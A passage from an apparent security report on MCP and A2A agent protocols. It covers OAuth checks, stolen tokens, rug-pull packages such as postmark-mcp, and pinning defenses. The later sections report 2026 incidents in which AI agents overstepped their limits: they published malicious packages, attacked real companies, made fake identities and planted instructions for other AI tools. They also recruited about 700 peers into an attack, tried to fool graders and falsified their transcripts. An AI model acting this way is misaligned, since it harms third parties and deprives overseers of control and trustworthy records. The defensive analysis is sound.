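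Another check protects against an attacker who plants a code instead of stealing one. The client sends a random value, called the state, when it opens the login page, and should check that the reply contains the same value. According to the security company Aikido, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.27 of the JavaScript package `@ai-sdk/mcp` sent the value but never compared it with the reply. An attacker could start a login to his own account and trick someone else into finishing it. The victim's agent might then save private work in the attacker's account.

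| Check | Attack it blocks | What it does not block |
|---|---|---|
| Proof key | A thief exchanges a code he intercepted | A client that sends the key to the attacker |
| State | An attacker plants a code for his own account | False login details |
| Issuer in the reply | A mix-up between two login services | False details that copy the genuine issuer |
| Issuer in the login details | A rogue server supplies a false exchange address | A client that expects the wrong service from the start |
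| Client secret tied to its issuer | A client gives one service's secret to another | Theft of the secret from the machine |
| Intended recipient in the token | A server reuses a token at another server | Use of a stolen token at the right server |
| Consent for each client | An old approval admits a malicious client | A user who approves the malicious client |

### Keys in ordinary files

The company's database and email servers run locally and don't use this login, so few of these checks protect them. The specification recommends that servers using STDIO take their credentials from the environment, where they are often values that a user has pasted into a settings file.

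*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, an April 2025 article by the security company Trail of Bits, explains why long-term keys are so common. Many services that people want to connect to a model do not support OAuth, so the user has to give the server an API key instead. Such a key may work for years and allow everything the account can do, unlike a short-lived OAuth token with narrow permissions. The malicious packages described earlier searched for files containing such keys, and Li and Gao found working GitHub tokens in settings that developers had published by mistake. Neither result shows what share of servers relies on long-term keys.

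Replacing keys with tokens reduces the damage but doesn't remove the problem, because clients have to store tokens too. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Mitiga demonstrated this in 2026 with Claude Code, which kept its OAuth tokens in plain text. Mitiga's researchers changed the tool's settings so that traffic to a remote server went through their own proxy, where they could read the token without having to copy the file that stored it. The connection seemed to work normally for the user, and the provider saw an ordinary login.

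They also installed a hook, a command that ran each time Claude Code loaded. If the user corrected the server's address, the hook changed it back. If the user got a new token, the proxy captured that one as well. Replacing a stolen token, the usual response, is therefore useless until someone removes the hook and restores the settings.

This demonstration assumes that the attacker can already change files on the machine, for example through a malicious package. Such an attacker can do a lot of other harm, but the altered settings can keep leaking tokens even after the user removes the package.

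### Servers without a login

Some servers require no credentials. *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that 53 percent of 8,774 remote servers, or about 4,650, had no login in December 2026. This figure is a rough guide, since it comes from an engineer's own blog and uses data from the directory AllMCPs. It also doesn't measure how many servers are vulnerable, because a server for searching public documentation may not need a login. The Apache Pinot server described earlier, however, exposed entire databases without one.

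*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a scan by the internet-monitoring company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026. The count does not show how many of these services allow access without a login.

### One customer in another's session

A login keeps customers' data separate only if the server also checks whose data each request concerns. Under the older revisions of MCP, the official Python SDK relied on the session ID alone, without checking that a request came from the user who had started the session.

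OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) describes the result, CVE-2026-52869, which has a severity of 7.1. Anyone with a valid login who learned or guessed another customer's session ID could send requests in that session. If the code-hosting server had this flaw, a malicious customer who found the company's session ID in a leaked log could use the tools as the company. Guessing a long random ID is impractical, so the attacker would normally need a leak. Version 1.27.2 fixed the flaw, and servers that didn't keep sessions were never affected.

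Upgrading may not be enough for a gateway, a shared service that connects many people to MCP servers, because all its users may look like the same client to the login service. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52869* advises developers to record the user's identity from the token as well as the client's. Otherwise, the new check only distinguishes between gateways, not between people using the same one.

A customer's data can also leak without an attacker, as with the misdirected replies in the TypeScript SDK.

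### What the July 2026 revision changed

A server that supports only the new revision of the Model Context Protocol has no protocol session to hijack. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists stricter login rules, which require clients to tie stored credentials to the login service that issued them and to register again if that service changes.

It also deprecates the automatic registration used in several confused deputy attacks, though the feature remains for older login services. Instead, a client can use a web address as its ID and publish a description of itself there. This links the client to a domain that the login service can verify. Since an attacker can also buy a domain, the user still has to notice an unfamiliar one.

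The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, describes the authorization changes as refinements of established OAuth practice, which seems right. Some coverage made stronger claims. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), for instance, reported in June that the revision "mandates OAuth 2.1". The final specification still makes authorization optional, and only recommends that servers supporting it over HTTP follow these rules.

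The same article summarizes Akamai's warnings about new risks in the work that the revision leaves to developers. Most of these risks come from trusting something the client sends.

**State held by the client.** A server can no longer rely on a protocol session to store the state of an unfinished task, so it may give the state to the client to send back later. Suppose a payments server asks the user to confirm a $20 refund and puts the amount in this state. A malicious user could change the amount to $2,000 before sending the state back. The server can detect the change if it signs the state with its own key. It should also tie the state to one user and one request, or someone could reuse a valid copy.

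Handles, the identifiers that the model copies from one call to the next, pose a related risk. Planted text could make the agent post a handle in a public issue or replace it with the attacker's own. A stolen handle is useless by itself if the server compares the handle's owner with the user's token on every call, so Kale's description of it as a valid credential holds only when the server skips that check. Long-running tasks need the same check, and an earlier experimental version of tasks in the Python SDK lacked authorization (CVE-2026-52870).

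Remote clients must now repeat the method and the tool's name in the headers of each HTTP request, so that a gateway can read them without opening the message body. An attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a destructive one in the body. If the gateway checks the header and the server acts on the body, the destructive call gets through. The specification now defines a standard error for such mismatches, but it protects only systems that compare the two.

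Developers can also set a tool's parameters to be copied into headers. Proxies often log headers, so a password or customer number in a header may end up in a log that many employees can read.

Every request also has a metadata object, which can contain the client's name and capabilities. Akamai warns that attackers can add entries to this object to gain permissions, though this works only if the server trusts those entries. For example, a server that unlocks administrator tools for any client calling itself an administrator's console has a serious flaw, because a client can send any name. Servers should base permissions on the validated token instead.

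**Cached results.** Servers now have to mark results such as tool lists and documents as public or private for caching. Neither Akamai's list, as SC Media reports it, nor Kale's article mentions this, but a wrong label could bring back leaks between customers. If a server marks one customer's document as public, a shared cache could give it to another customer.

**Web interfaces in the AI application.** MCP Apps, a protocol extension, lets a server supply a small web page that the host displays beside the conversation. An attacker might store a script in a customer record. If the server includes that record in its page without sanitizing it, the script runs when an employee opens the page. This attack, called cross-site scripting, has long affected ordinary websites. The host's sandbox should keep the script away from the rest of the application, but the page can still show a false message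 or a convincing login form, and a user who trusts the AI application may enter a password.

None of the changes protects a company whose software still uses an older revision. According to Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0*, the older line of the Python SDK still followed the November 2025 revision on 31 July and did not validate issuers. A company therefore has to check which revision each client and server use when they connect, because a client that supports the new rules may fall back to the old ones for an older server.

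## What can go wrong after a server has been approved?

Secure logins don't protect against changes to the server itself. When the programmers installed the email server, they approved its name, the command that starts it, and whatever they read of its code and tool descriptions. All of these can change later, and most clients will still trust the server.

The most direct threat is a rug pull, in which a developer turns hostile and releases a harmful update. Someone who has hijacked the developer's account can do the same. An approved server can also become dangerous while its own version number stays the same, or because nobody has updated it for a year.

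### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. It had put the code for its MCP server on GitHub, but says it had not published the server on npm. On 15 September 2025, someone using the account name phanpak published it there as `postmark-mcp`. According to Koi, the security company that exposed the package, phanpak had copied Postmark's code, and versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 were harmless.

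Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy (BCC) of outgoing mail to the developer's address. Recipients cannot see a blind copy, and the tool's reply to the agent named only the intended recipient, so neither had any sign of it.

Koi says that the server copied every email, but the code of version 1.0.18, printed in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), differs from that account. The server had two tools for sending mail, one for ordinary messages and one for messages built from a template, and only the first added the copy.

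Two common safeguards would not have stopped this leak. An approval prompt would have missed the copy because it shows the recipient and text that the agent supplies, and the server added the copy after approval. Restricting the server's network access to Postmark would have failed because Postmark's own machines delivered the copy. Snyk's advice to block the attacker's domain in outgoing network traffic would have failed for the same reason.

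Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in version 1.0.16. The developer did not answer Koi's questions, and by 25 September the package was gone from npm. But installed copies kept forwarding mail, so Postmark told users to remove the package, search their email logs, and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email.

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20 percent were in active use, counted these as 300 organizations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure was measured. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, some from before the malicious version. Many downloads may also have come from mirrors and security scanners, which fetch each new release, and the developer published more than 15 releases in three days.

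It is also unclear who removed the package. Koi says the developer did, but Help Net Security reported in 2026 that npm lets an owner remove a package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. If that rule applied in 2025, either npm removed the package itself or its downloads had already fallen from 1,500 a week to fewer than 300.

This tool turned malicious after two days, although Koi presents the case as a warning that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns. It was a look-alike as well as a rug pull, and anyone who first installed it after 17 September got the malicious version from the start. The case shows how little code a rug pull needs, but it is weak evidence that attackers patiently build trust first.

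### Approving a name instead of a command

In the coding application Cursor, a project's shared files can include a list of MCP servers and the commands that start them. Cursor asked each user to approve a server once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that this approval covered only the server's name in the list. They added a server with a harmless command to a shared repository, had the user approve it, and then replaced the command with one that gave them control of the user's machine. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and ran it again each time the user opened the project.

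The flaw affected versions 1.2.4 and earlier. According to *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), the attacker needed either write access to a repository branch the victim was using or a way to change files on the victim's machine. A stranger would not normally have either, but a contractor or someone with a colleague's stolen password might. The security company Tenable says nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

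Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Since then, any change to an entry, even an added space, has required new approval. But if an entry makes Cursor download and start `postmark-mcp`, the package can change while the entry stays the same, so no new approval is required.

### Changes without an update

Even if the settings name an exact version of a server, its dependencies, the other packages it imports, can still change. In Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026), James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight describes a server in his company's lab whose settings named one fixed release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP SDK and the encryption library.

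The cause was uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. The project had a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, but uvx ignored it. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it selected dependency versions from PyPI again. Most starts reused an earlier build, but the cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days.

If a malicious version of a dependency stays up for 11 hours, as the tampered Claude Code extension did, a server that rebuilds every two days has roughly a one in four chance of picking it up. If the version stays up for 36 minutes, the chance is just over 1 percent. Corelight found that the recommended installation methods for 23 of 35 servers could pull in new dependencies this way. The sample was small, and Corelight did not choose it at random but took the servers from two vendor catalogs and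 its own lab.

A remote server can change without any download. Its operator may change it, and so may someone who buys the business or takes control of the machine.

The server's domain can also change hands. If the operator forgets to renew it, someone else can buy it and obtain a valid encryption certificate, since a certificate usually proves only control of the domain. The company's client will then connect to the new owner's server and may send it a stored key. The new owner can also copy the old tool descriptions so that nothing looks different. An expired domain is dangerous for local servers too if a package's developer used it for email, because the buyer can receive password-reset messages and may be able to take over the developer's account.

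The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security examined 15,465 indexed MCP servers and found some with expired domains and others behind consumer tunnels, which are services that give a home computer a public address. An attacker could exploit an expired domain, but its expiry doesn't show that an attack has occurred.

### Old flaws, old keys and altered settings

A server that never changes gets no security fixes. In a study of abandoned servers, Glow Labs found the most serious flaw in one that lets an agent control a browser through a program called Puppeteer. Help Net Security explains that planted text can make the agent start a different program on the machine instead of the browser. The user approved web browsing, and the host treats the new program as covered by that approval.

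The maintainers closed Glow's report because they had archived the server in May 2025. Glow has not seen anyone exploit the flaws. The flaws have no CVE numbers, and the servers do not appear in a project's list of dependencies, so ordinary scanners have nothing to match. npm's removal rule also prevents the owners from withdrawing popular packages such as `server-github`, which had 185,239 downloads in one week.

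Fix times for maintained software vary widely. Fixes took 13 days for Cursor, 33 days for Apache Doris, and about six months for Anthropic's Git server, while Alibaba declined to fix its server. Researchers chose to publicize these cases, so they don't show how long a fix typically takes.

Users can also fail to install available fixes. Hou and colleagues point out that people return to an older version when a new one breaks something, and that unofficial installers may supply an outdated copy. As of September 2025, most of the installers they examined pointed to packages that hadn't had a new version in months. Those packages aren't necessarily vulnerable, since a small server may need no changes.

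Permissions tend to remain in place after they are no longer needed. Suppose a programmer gives the database server write access to correct invoices once. The server keeps that access until someone removes it. Uninstalling the email server doesn't cancel its key to the support mailbox either, so a copy of that key in an old backup still works.

Updates can also leave old access in place. Hou and colleagues warn that a server may load new code but keep its open connections and stored credentials, so a user whose rights the company has withdrawn might stay connected. Their example is a 2022 demonstration on Microsoft's Azure login service, not an MCP case.

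Configuration drift occurs when small changes accumulate until a server's settings no longer match what someone reviewed. At the company, one programmer might open the database server to the office network so that a colleague can test something. Another might switch it to an administrator's account because a query failed. Together, these changes would give everyone in the office full control of the customer database. On a remote server with many customers, a single wrong setting can expose all of them. Hou and colleagues recommend regularly comparing the active settings with an approved copy, but they did not measure how often drift occurs.

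### How pinning works

Pinning replaces trust in a name with a comparison of contents. For tool descriptions, a host would do the following:

1. When the user approves the server, the host requests its list of tools and puts each tool's name, description, schema and annotations in a fixed order.
2. It computes a hash of each tool's text, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does, and stores it with the text.
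3. At each new connection, and whenever the server announces a change, it requests the list again and computes new hashes.
4. If a hash differs or a new tool appears, the host withholds that tool from the model and shows the user the old and new text.

The host must compare new tool descriptions with the approved ones before the model reads them, because a poisoned description can influence the model even if the tool is never called. The host should check any other instructions from the server in the same way. Servers that legitimately vary their tools, for example by user, will cause false alarms.

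For a local server, the company also needs to pin the package and every dependency by hash. Corelight pinned five servers this way, installing each once from a lock file and then starting the installed copy directly. Over the next two weeks, Corelight started them 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the original list.

| Change after approval | Pinned settings entry | Pinned package and dependencies | Pinned tool descriptions |
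|---|---|---|---|
| New command in a shared settings file, as in Cursor | Stops it | No effect | No effect, because the command has already run |
| New package version with one extra line, as in `postmark-mcp` | Helps only if the entry names a version | Stops it | No effect |
| New version of a dependency | No effect | Stops it | Usually no effect |
| Harmful code that was present from the start but acts later | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the description changes |
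| New description on a remote server | No effect | Nothing to compare | Stops it |
| New behavior behind the same description on a remote server | No effect | Nothing to compare | No effect |

The survey's example of a server that turns malicious on its second run belongs in the fourth row. Pinned descriptions would have caught it, but only because Hou and colleagues gave the second version a new description that openly mentions filtering out scandals, while a real attacker would keep the original description.

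The last row is the largest gap. A description covers what a tool should do, and a matching hash shows only that the description hasn't changed. If the operator of the code-hosting server starts keeping a copy of every file the agent sends, no comparison the company makes will reveal it. Regular tests with made-up data would not detect secret copying either, and a malicious operator might recognize them, so limiting what the server receives is more reliable.

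In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) ask where in the system someone can first stop each attack and where a fallback belongs, using the rug pull as an example. They find that existing defenses concentrate on tools and leave gaps in registries and the supply chain. A store that checks new releases could stop a harmful package update for everyone, while pinning a version protects only the user who pins it.

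### When to accept an update

Pinning a server to a fixed version blocks hijacked releases, but it also blocks security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages, including some that mattered for security, were already older than the versions uvx would have installed that day. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night and updates any affected server the next morning.

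A small company probably cannot review every release, but it can treat different updates differently.

| Update | Workable rule |
|---|---|
| Fix for a flaw that attackers are using or can easily reach | Disconnect the server, read the changes the same day, and pin the fixed version before reconnecting |
| Other security fix | Read the changes and install it within a week |
| New features | Wait two weeks, or skip the release |
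| Dependencies | Check the locked list for known flaws every night, and update it when the check finds one or once a month |
| Tool description | Block the tool until someone has compared the old and new text |
| Command, account or permission in the settings | Have a second person approve it, with an end date for temporary access |
| Change to a remote server's program | Expect no warning, keep its token narrow and short-lived, and review the server again if its owner or domain changes |
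| No further updates, because the maintainer has stopped | Replace the server and cancel its keys |

The two-week wait is a judgement based on a few cases. Defenders took no more than a day to report or stop the hijacked 2026 releases described earlier. The malicious `postmark-mcp` was available for up to eight days, so a one-week wait might have been too short. Waiting two weeks does little against code that stays dormant for longer than that.

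Hou and colleagues recommend that a server automatically return to its last stable version if an update fails, but that version may contain the flaw the update was meant to fix. After a failed security update, the company should leave the server disconnected until someone has looked at it.

A hijacker can also call a malicious release an urgent security fix to get it past the waiting period. Before making an exception, the company should look for confirmation outside the package's own page, for example from the researcher who reported the flaw.

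## What happens when the agent itself is the attacker?

Pinning keeps an approved server from changing but does not control what the agent does with it. An agent with trustworthy servers and a valid login can still do harm in three ways.

| Case | Source of the harmful step | Example at the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | A stranger's text in the data it reads | A planted issue makes the agent email customer records to an outsider |
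| Agent misled by another agent | A message, result or stored note from an agent it works with | A partner's billing agent asks for every customer record, and the company's agent sends them |
| Agent that exceeds its authority | The model's own attempt to finish its task | The agent may only read the database, finds an administrator's password in an old file, and uses it to correct an invoice |

The earlier list of six attackers includes an agent only if somebody has compromised it. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported agents that had attacked real systems without an outside attacker.

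### Why the logs look normal

Suppose the agent uses the company's password to read 40 customer records from a database. A programmer may have asked for a report, or the query may have been prompted by a planted issue, another agent or the model itself. The log entry is the same in every case, because the database receives only a valid password and a permitted query.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the agent had read before the call and, if another agent was involved, the chain of messages back to a person. When an agent exceeds its authority on its own, there may be no suspicious text to find, only the model's reasoning, which the host may not have kept.

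The Coalition for Secure AI warns that weak authentication lets attackers impersonate an agent, which corrupts the audit trail. It also warns that developers write overly permissive tools because they assume the model will use them safely. A server built on that assumption has no protection against a model that misuses its tools.

### How agents delegate through A2A

Suppose the company's support agent uses Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for handing tasks between agents, to have a payments firm's billing agent check an invoice:

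1. The support agent fetches the billing agent's Agent Card, usually from a standard address on the payments firm's domain. The card gives the agent's name, skills, web address and accepted login methods.
2. The support agent, or its developer, compares the listed skills with the task and decides whether to use the billing agent.
3. The support agent sends a message, normally with a credential. The billing agent either answers directly or opens a task with its own identifier.
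4. The billing agent works with its own tools, which the support agent cannot see. It may ask for more information or pass part of the work to a third agent.
5. It returns its answer and any files, and the support agent's model reads them.

MCP can also connect agents to each other. Gaire and colleagues describe a coding agent that calls a database agent as if the database agent were an MCP server. In both protocols, the called agent's answer enters a model's context as text, so a compromised agent can put instructions in its answer, just as an outsider can put them in an issue.

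**False identity.** A malicious agent can make false claims in its card, as in the Agent Network Protocol. A malicious publisher can also sign a card, just as it can sign a package. Version 0.3 of A2A, from July 2025, added support for signatures but did not require them.

**Excessive delegation.** The billing agent needs only one invoice. If the support agent sends it a token for the whole customer database, and the billing agent forwards this token to a translation agent, a third program can read every record. The translation agent receives only the billing agent's request and cannot easily check whether the programmer wanted it. Anbiaee and colleagues are concerned that A2A tokens stay valid too long. This problem is more serious here because each handover gives another program a copy of the token.

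**Shared memory.** Companies often give several agents the same folder, database or notes, although A2A doesn't require agents to share their memory. Gaire and colleagues warn that malicious content can persist in this shared memory across sessions and reach other agents. Removing the first compromised agent therefore doesn't remove the instructions it stored.

Whether such an instruction spreads depends on how many agents read it and how many of them pass it on. Suppose 30 agents read a planted note, and each has a 5 percent chance of obeying it and leaving a copy for 30 new readers. Each compromised agent compromises 1.5 others on average, so the number of compromised agents tends to grow until new readers run out. With ten readers per note, each compromises only 0.5 others on average, and the instruction usually dies out. Limiting who can read a shared note can therefore help as much as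 making the model more resistant.

These arguments are based on how the protocols work. The 2026 incidents provide evidence of agents misleading and recruiting one another, but they don't test A2A. The accounts by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI mention neither A2A nor MCP, so they aren't evidence about flaws in the protocols.

### A Claude model's package on 15 systems

After OpenAI disclosed its incident in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations in six runs. The earliest incidents dated from April.

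In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open. The models had their normal safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for released models.

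One of the models, Mythos 5, found that a fictional company's setup instructions for employees named a Python package nobody had published. It published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner. The package stole credentials from it, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into that company's infrastructure.

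Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. When scanners began installing the package, the model treated them as part of the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage Anthropic found. In four runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data. It recognized in all four that the system was real but continued. An internal research model broke into a third organization's application but stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

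Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their training to act as people intend). That reasonably describes how each incident began, since the models had been told to attack and misinformed about where they were, but it describes Opus 4.7's later conduct less well. Anthropic also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior", regardless of what the model believed.

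### Fake identities in AISI's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
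| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with one in 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't reliably predict how either model would behave elsewhere. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

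That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

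The agent also planted instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them. If one of those tools had obeyed, it would have been hijacked by another agent, with no hostile person behind the attack. The agent left public offers to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also made the task appear to have no permitted solution, which probably encouraged the agent to look for unpermitted ones. But some agents behaved this way even with all the instructions they needed. None escaped its sandbox. AISI noticed the problem on 28 July because of unusual outgoing traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour.

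### How about 700 agents joined one attack

The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, involved extensive cooperation between agents. It began with a package store inside OpenAI that supplied software to agents in training and tests. Many agents shared one credential for the store. In May, agents began using the store to leave notes for one another, and they didn't need to exploit a security flaw because the credential was valid.

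OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were exchanging messages through the store. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the store unavailable, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store and removed the shared credential from new work. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board and access to the internet through another flaw.

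The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents used passwords and tokens that others had accidentally published, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 production workers (the programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level control across several clusters of machines.

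OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed a breach.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

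By one estimate, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon began delegating work to one another. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work directly or indirectly from this agent. Some agents acted as recruiters, pressing others to risk ruining their own tasks by running experiments for the group's benefit.

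Agents chose their own names on the board, and after cases of impersonation they devised a way to sign messages cryptographically. A signature could show which agent had sent an order, but not whether that agent had the authority to give it.

Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in. They recognized that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. A LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out. Unlike the hijacked agents of earlier sections, the recruits followed instructions that no hostile person wrote. The attack combined two of the three cases, because some agents exceeded their authority and then drew in others.

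The agents' original motive was to pass the test. Many had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. The agents believed this program would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI did not use such a check.

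This belief led some agents to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which the command shown was not the one that ran, or the output was false. All the cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors use logs separate from the transcripts. Even so, a company should not treat a record as reliable if the agent can alter it.

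Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze the material. They warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too favorably. OpenAI's own report supports their account of the broad course of the attack, but finer judgements about the agents' motives are less certain.

The agents' shared storage remained dangerous after the attack ended. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model in a separate test found key material and code that earlier agents had left there. It used them to make itself a valid administrator credential, without anyone having to send it a message.

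### One attacker in several roles

The earlier classification assigns each attacker a starting position, such as a package account or a login on a shared server. The agents in these incidents started with none of the positions they later used and acquired them along the way.

| Role | What agents did in the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious developer | Published a harmful package (Anthropic) and offered harmful code to an open-source project (AISI) |
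| Outside attacker | Planted instructions for other people's AI tools (AISI) |
| Malicious user | Used other people's valid credentials to reach private data (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Source of harmful instructions to other agents | Assigned parts of an attack (OpenAI) and left accounts for later agents to use (AISI) |

One agent can take several of these roles. In a single run, Mythos 5 acted as a malicious developer when it published its package, and then as a malicious user when it used the credentials the package stole.

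The phase also depends on whose system is being considered. For Anthropic, the problem occurred in the operation phase, because an agent in use did something nobody wanted. For the 15 systems that installed the package, it was malicious from its creation. Their owners could not have prevented the attack by choosing their own agents carefully.

Agents also act faster than people can review their work. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report to 17,613 agent actions between 9 and 13 July. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 49 hours, and many would make little sense without the ones before them. A person can therefore realistically approve every call from an agent that makes a few dozen a day, but not from hundreds of agents working in parallel.

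### Were these only failures of testing?

All three organizations point out that the conditions were unusual. Classifiers were off, and AISI and Anthropic had left internet access open, one deliberately and the other by mistake. The tests asked models to attack something, and many tasks at OpenAI had no permitted solution. The OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype, trained to be persistent and not intended for release. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

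OpenAI also tested how much its normal safeguards would have helped. With the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked its models' actions.

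This is good evidence that an ordinary user of these products is unlikely to set off an attack on the scale of July's. But the developers ran or reported these checks themselves, after the event and with the known behavior in mind. A hundredfold reduction also leaves some risk when many agents run at once. If the reduction applied evenly to the roughly 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and it took only one agent to start the main message board. Fewer agents would join those seven, though.

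The safeguards are also less suited to small breaches of authority. A cyber classifier is built to detect dangerous hacking. If the company's agent found a database password in an old file and used it to correct an invoice, its actions would not resemble hacking, and the programmer might even be pleased that the invoice was right.

OpenAI found such behavior in training on ordinary office work. In May 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not open without internet access. It tried and failed to get around the block through the package store. Another agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine to change the time. In such cases, training rewarded the model for succeeding, which can make the behavior more common.

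These tasks did not ask the agents to attack anything, so the unusual purpose of the cybersecurity tests does not explain what happened. Agents doing ordinary work also run into broken links, missing functions and passwords left in files. None of the three organizations reports how often a released model, with its safeguards on, exceeds its authority in these situations.

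## What should defenders do first?

A company cannot tell in advance whether the next harmful call will come from a malicious package, a planted issue or the agent's own attempt to finish a task, and it cannot put every remedy in place at once. Controls that limit damage whatever the cause should therefore come early, even if a more specialized control would stop a particular attack more reliably.

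Six questions help to compare controls:

- Do attackers really use the attacks that the control addresses? Fake servers and stolen credentials have had victims, while most evidence on tool poisoning comes from laboratories.
- How easy are those attacks?
- What permissions would a successful attacker get?
- How many kinds of attacker, and how many phases, does the control cover?
- What does it cost in money, time and tasks that the agent can no longer do?
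- How much damage is still possible if the control fails?

An attack can be easy to carry out and still have few confirmed victims. Anyone with a free account can plant instructions in a public issue tracker, but nearly all the published cases are demonstrations. A company that waited for confirmed victims would defend against one of the easiest attacks last. Real thefts may also go unnoticed, because theft through an agent can look like ordinary use in the logs.

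### What existing products cover

In the MCP-DPT study, Rostamzadeh and colleagues assigned each of 49 attacks to the part of the system that could stop it earliest. They then judged which attacks each of 13 defenses could address. The attack counts below come from their detailed list, and the percentages come from their summary.

| Part of the system | Attacks assigned to it | Highest coverage by one defense |
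|---|---|---|
| Model and its training | 9 | 44% |
| Host | 13 | 38% |
| Client and SDK | 11 | 36% |
| Server | 6 | 50% |
| Network connection | 4 | 50% |
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | 100% |

They also sorted defenses by method. Five scan settings and tool descriptions before use, five watch the agent at work, four put a barrier between the agent and its tools, and two intervene in the model's choice of tool. (Two of the defenses use more than one method.)

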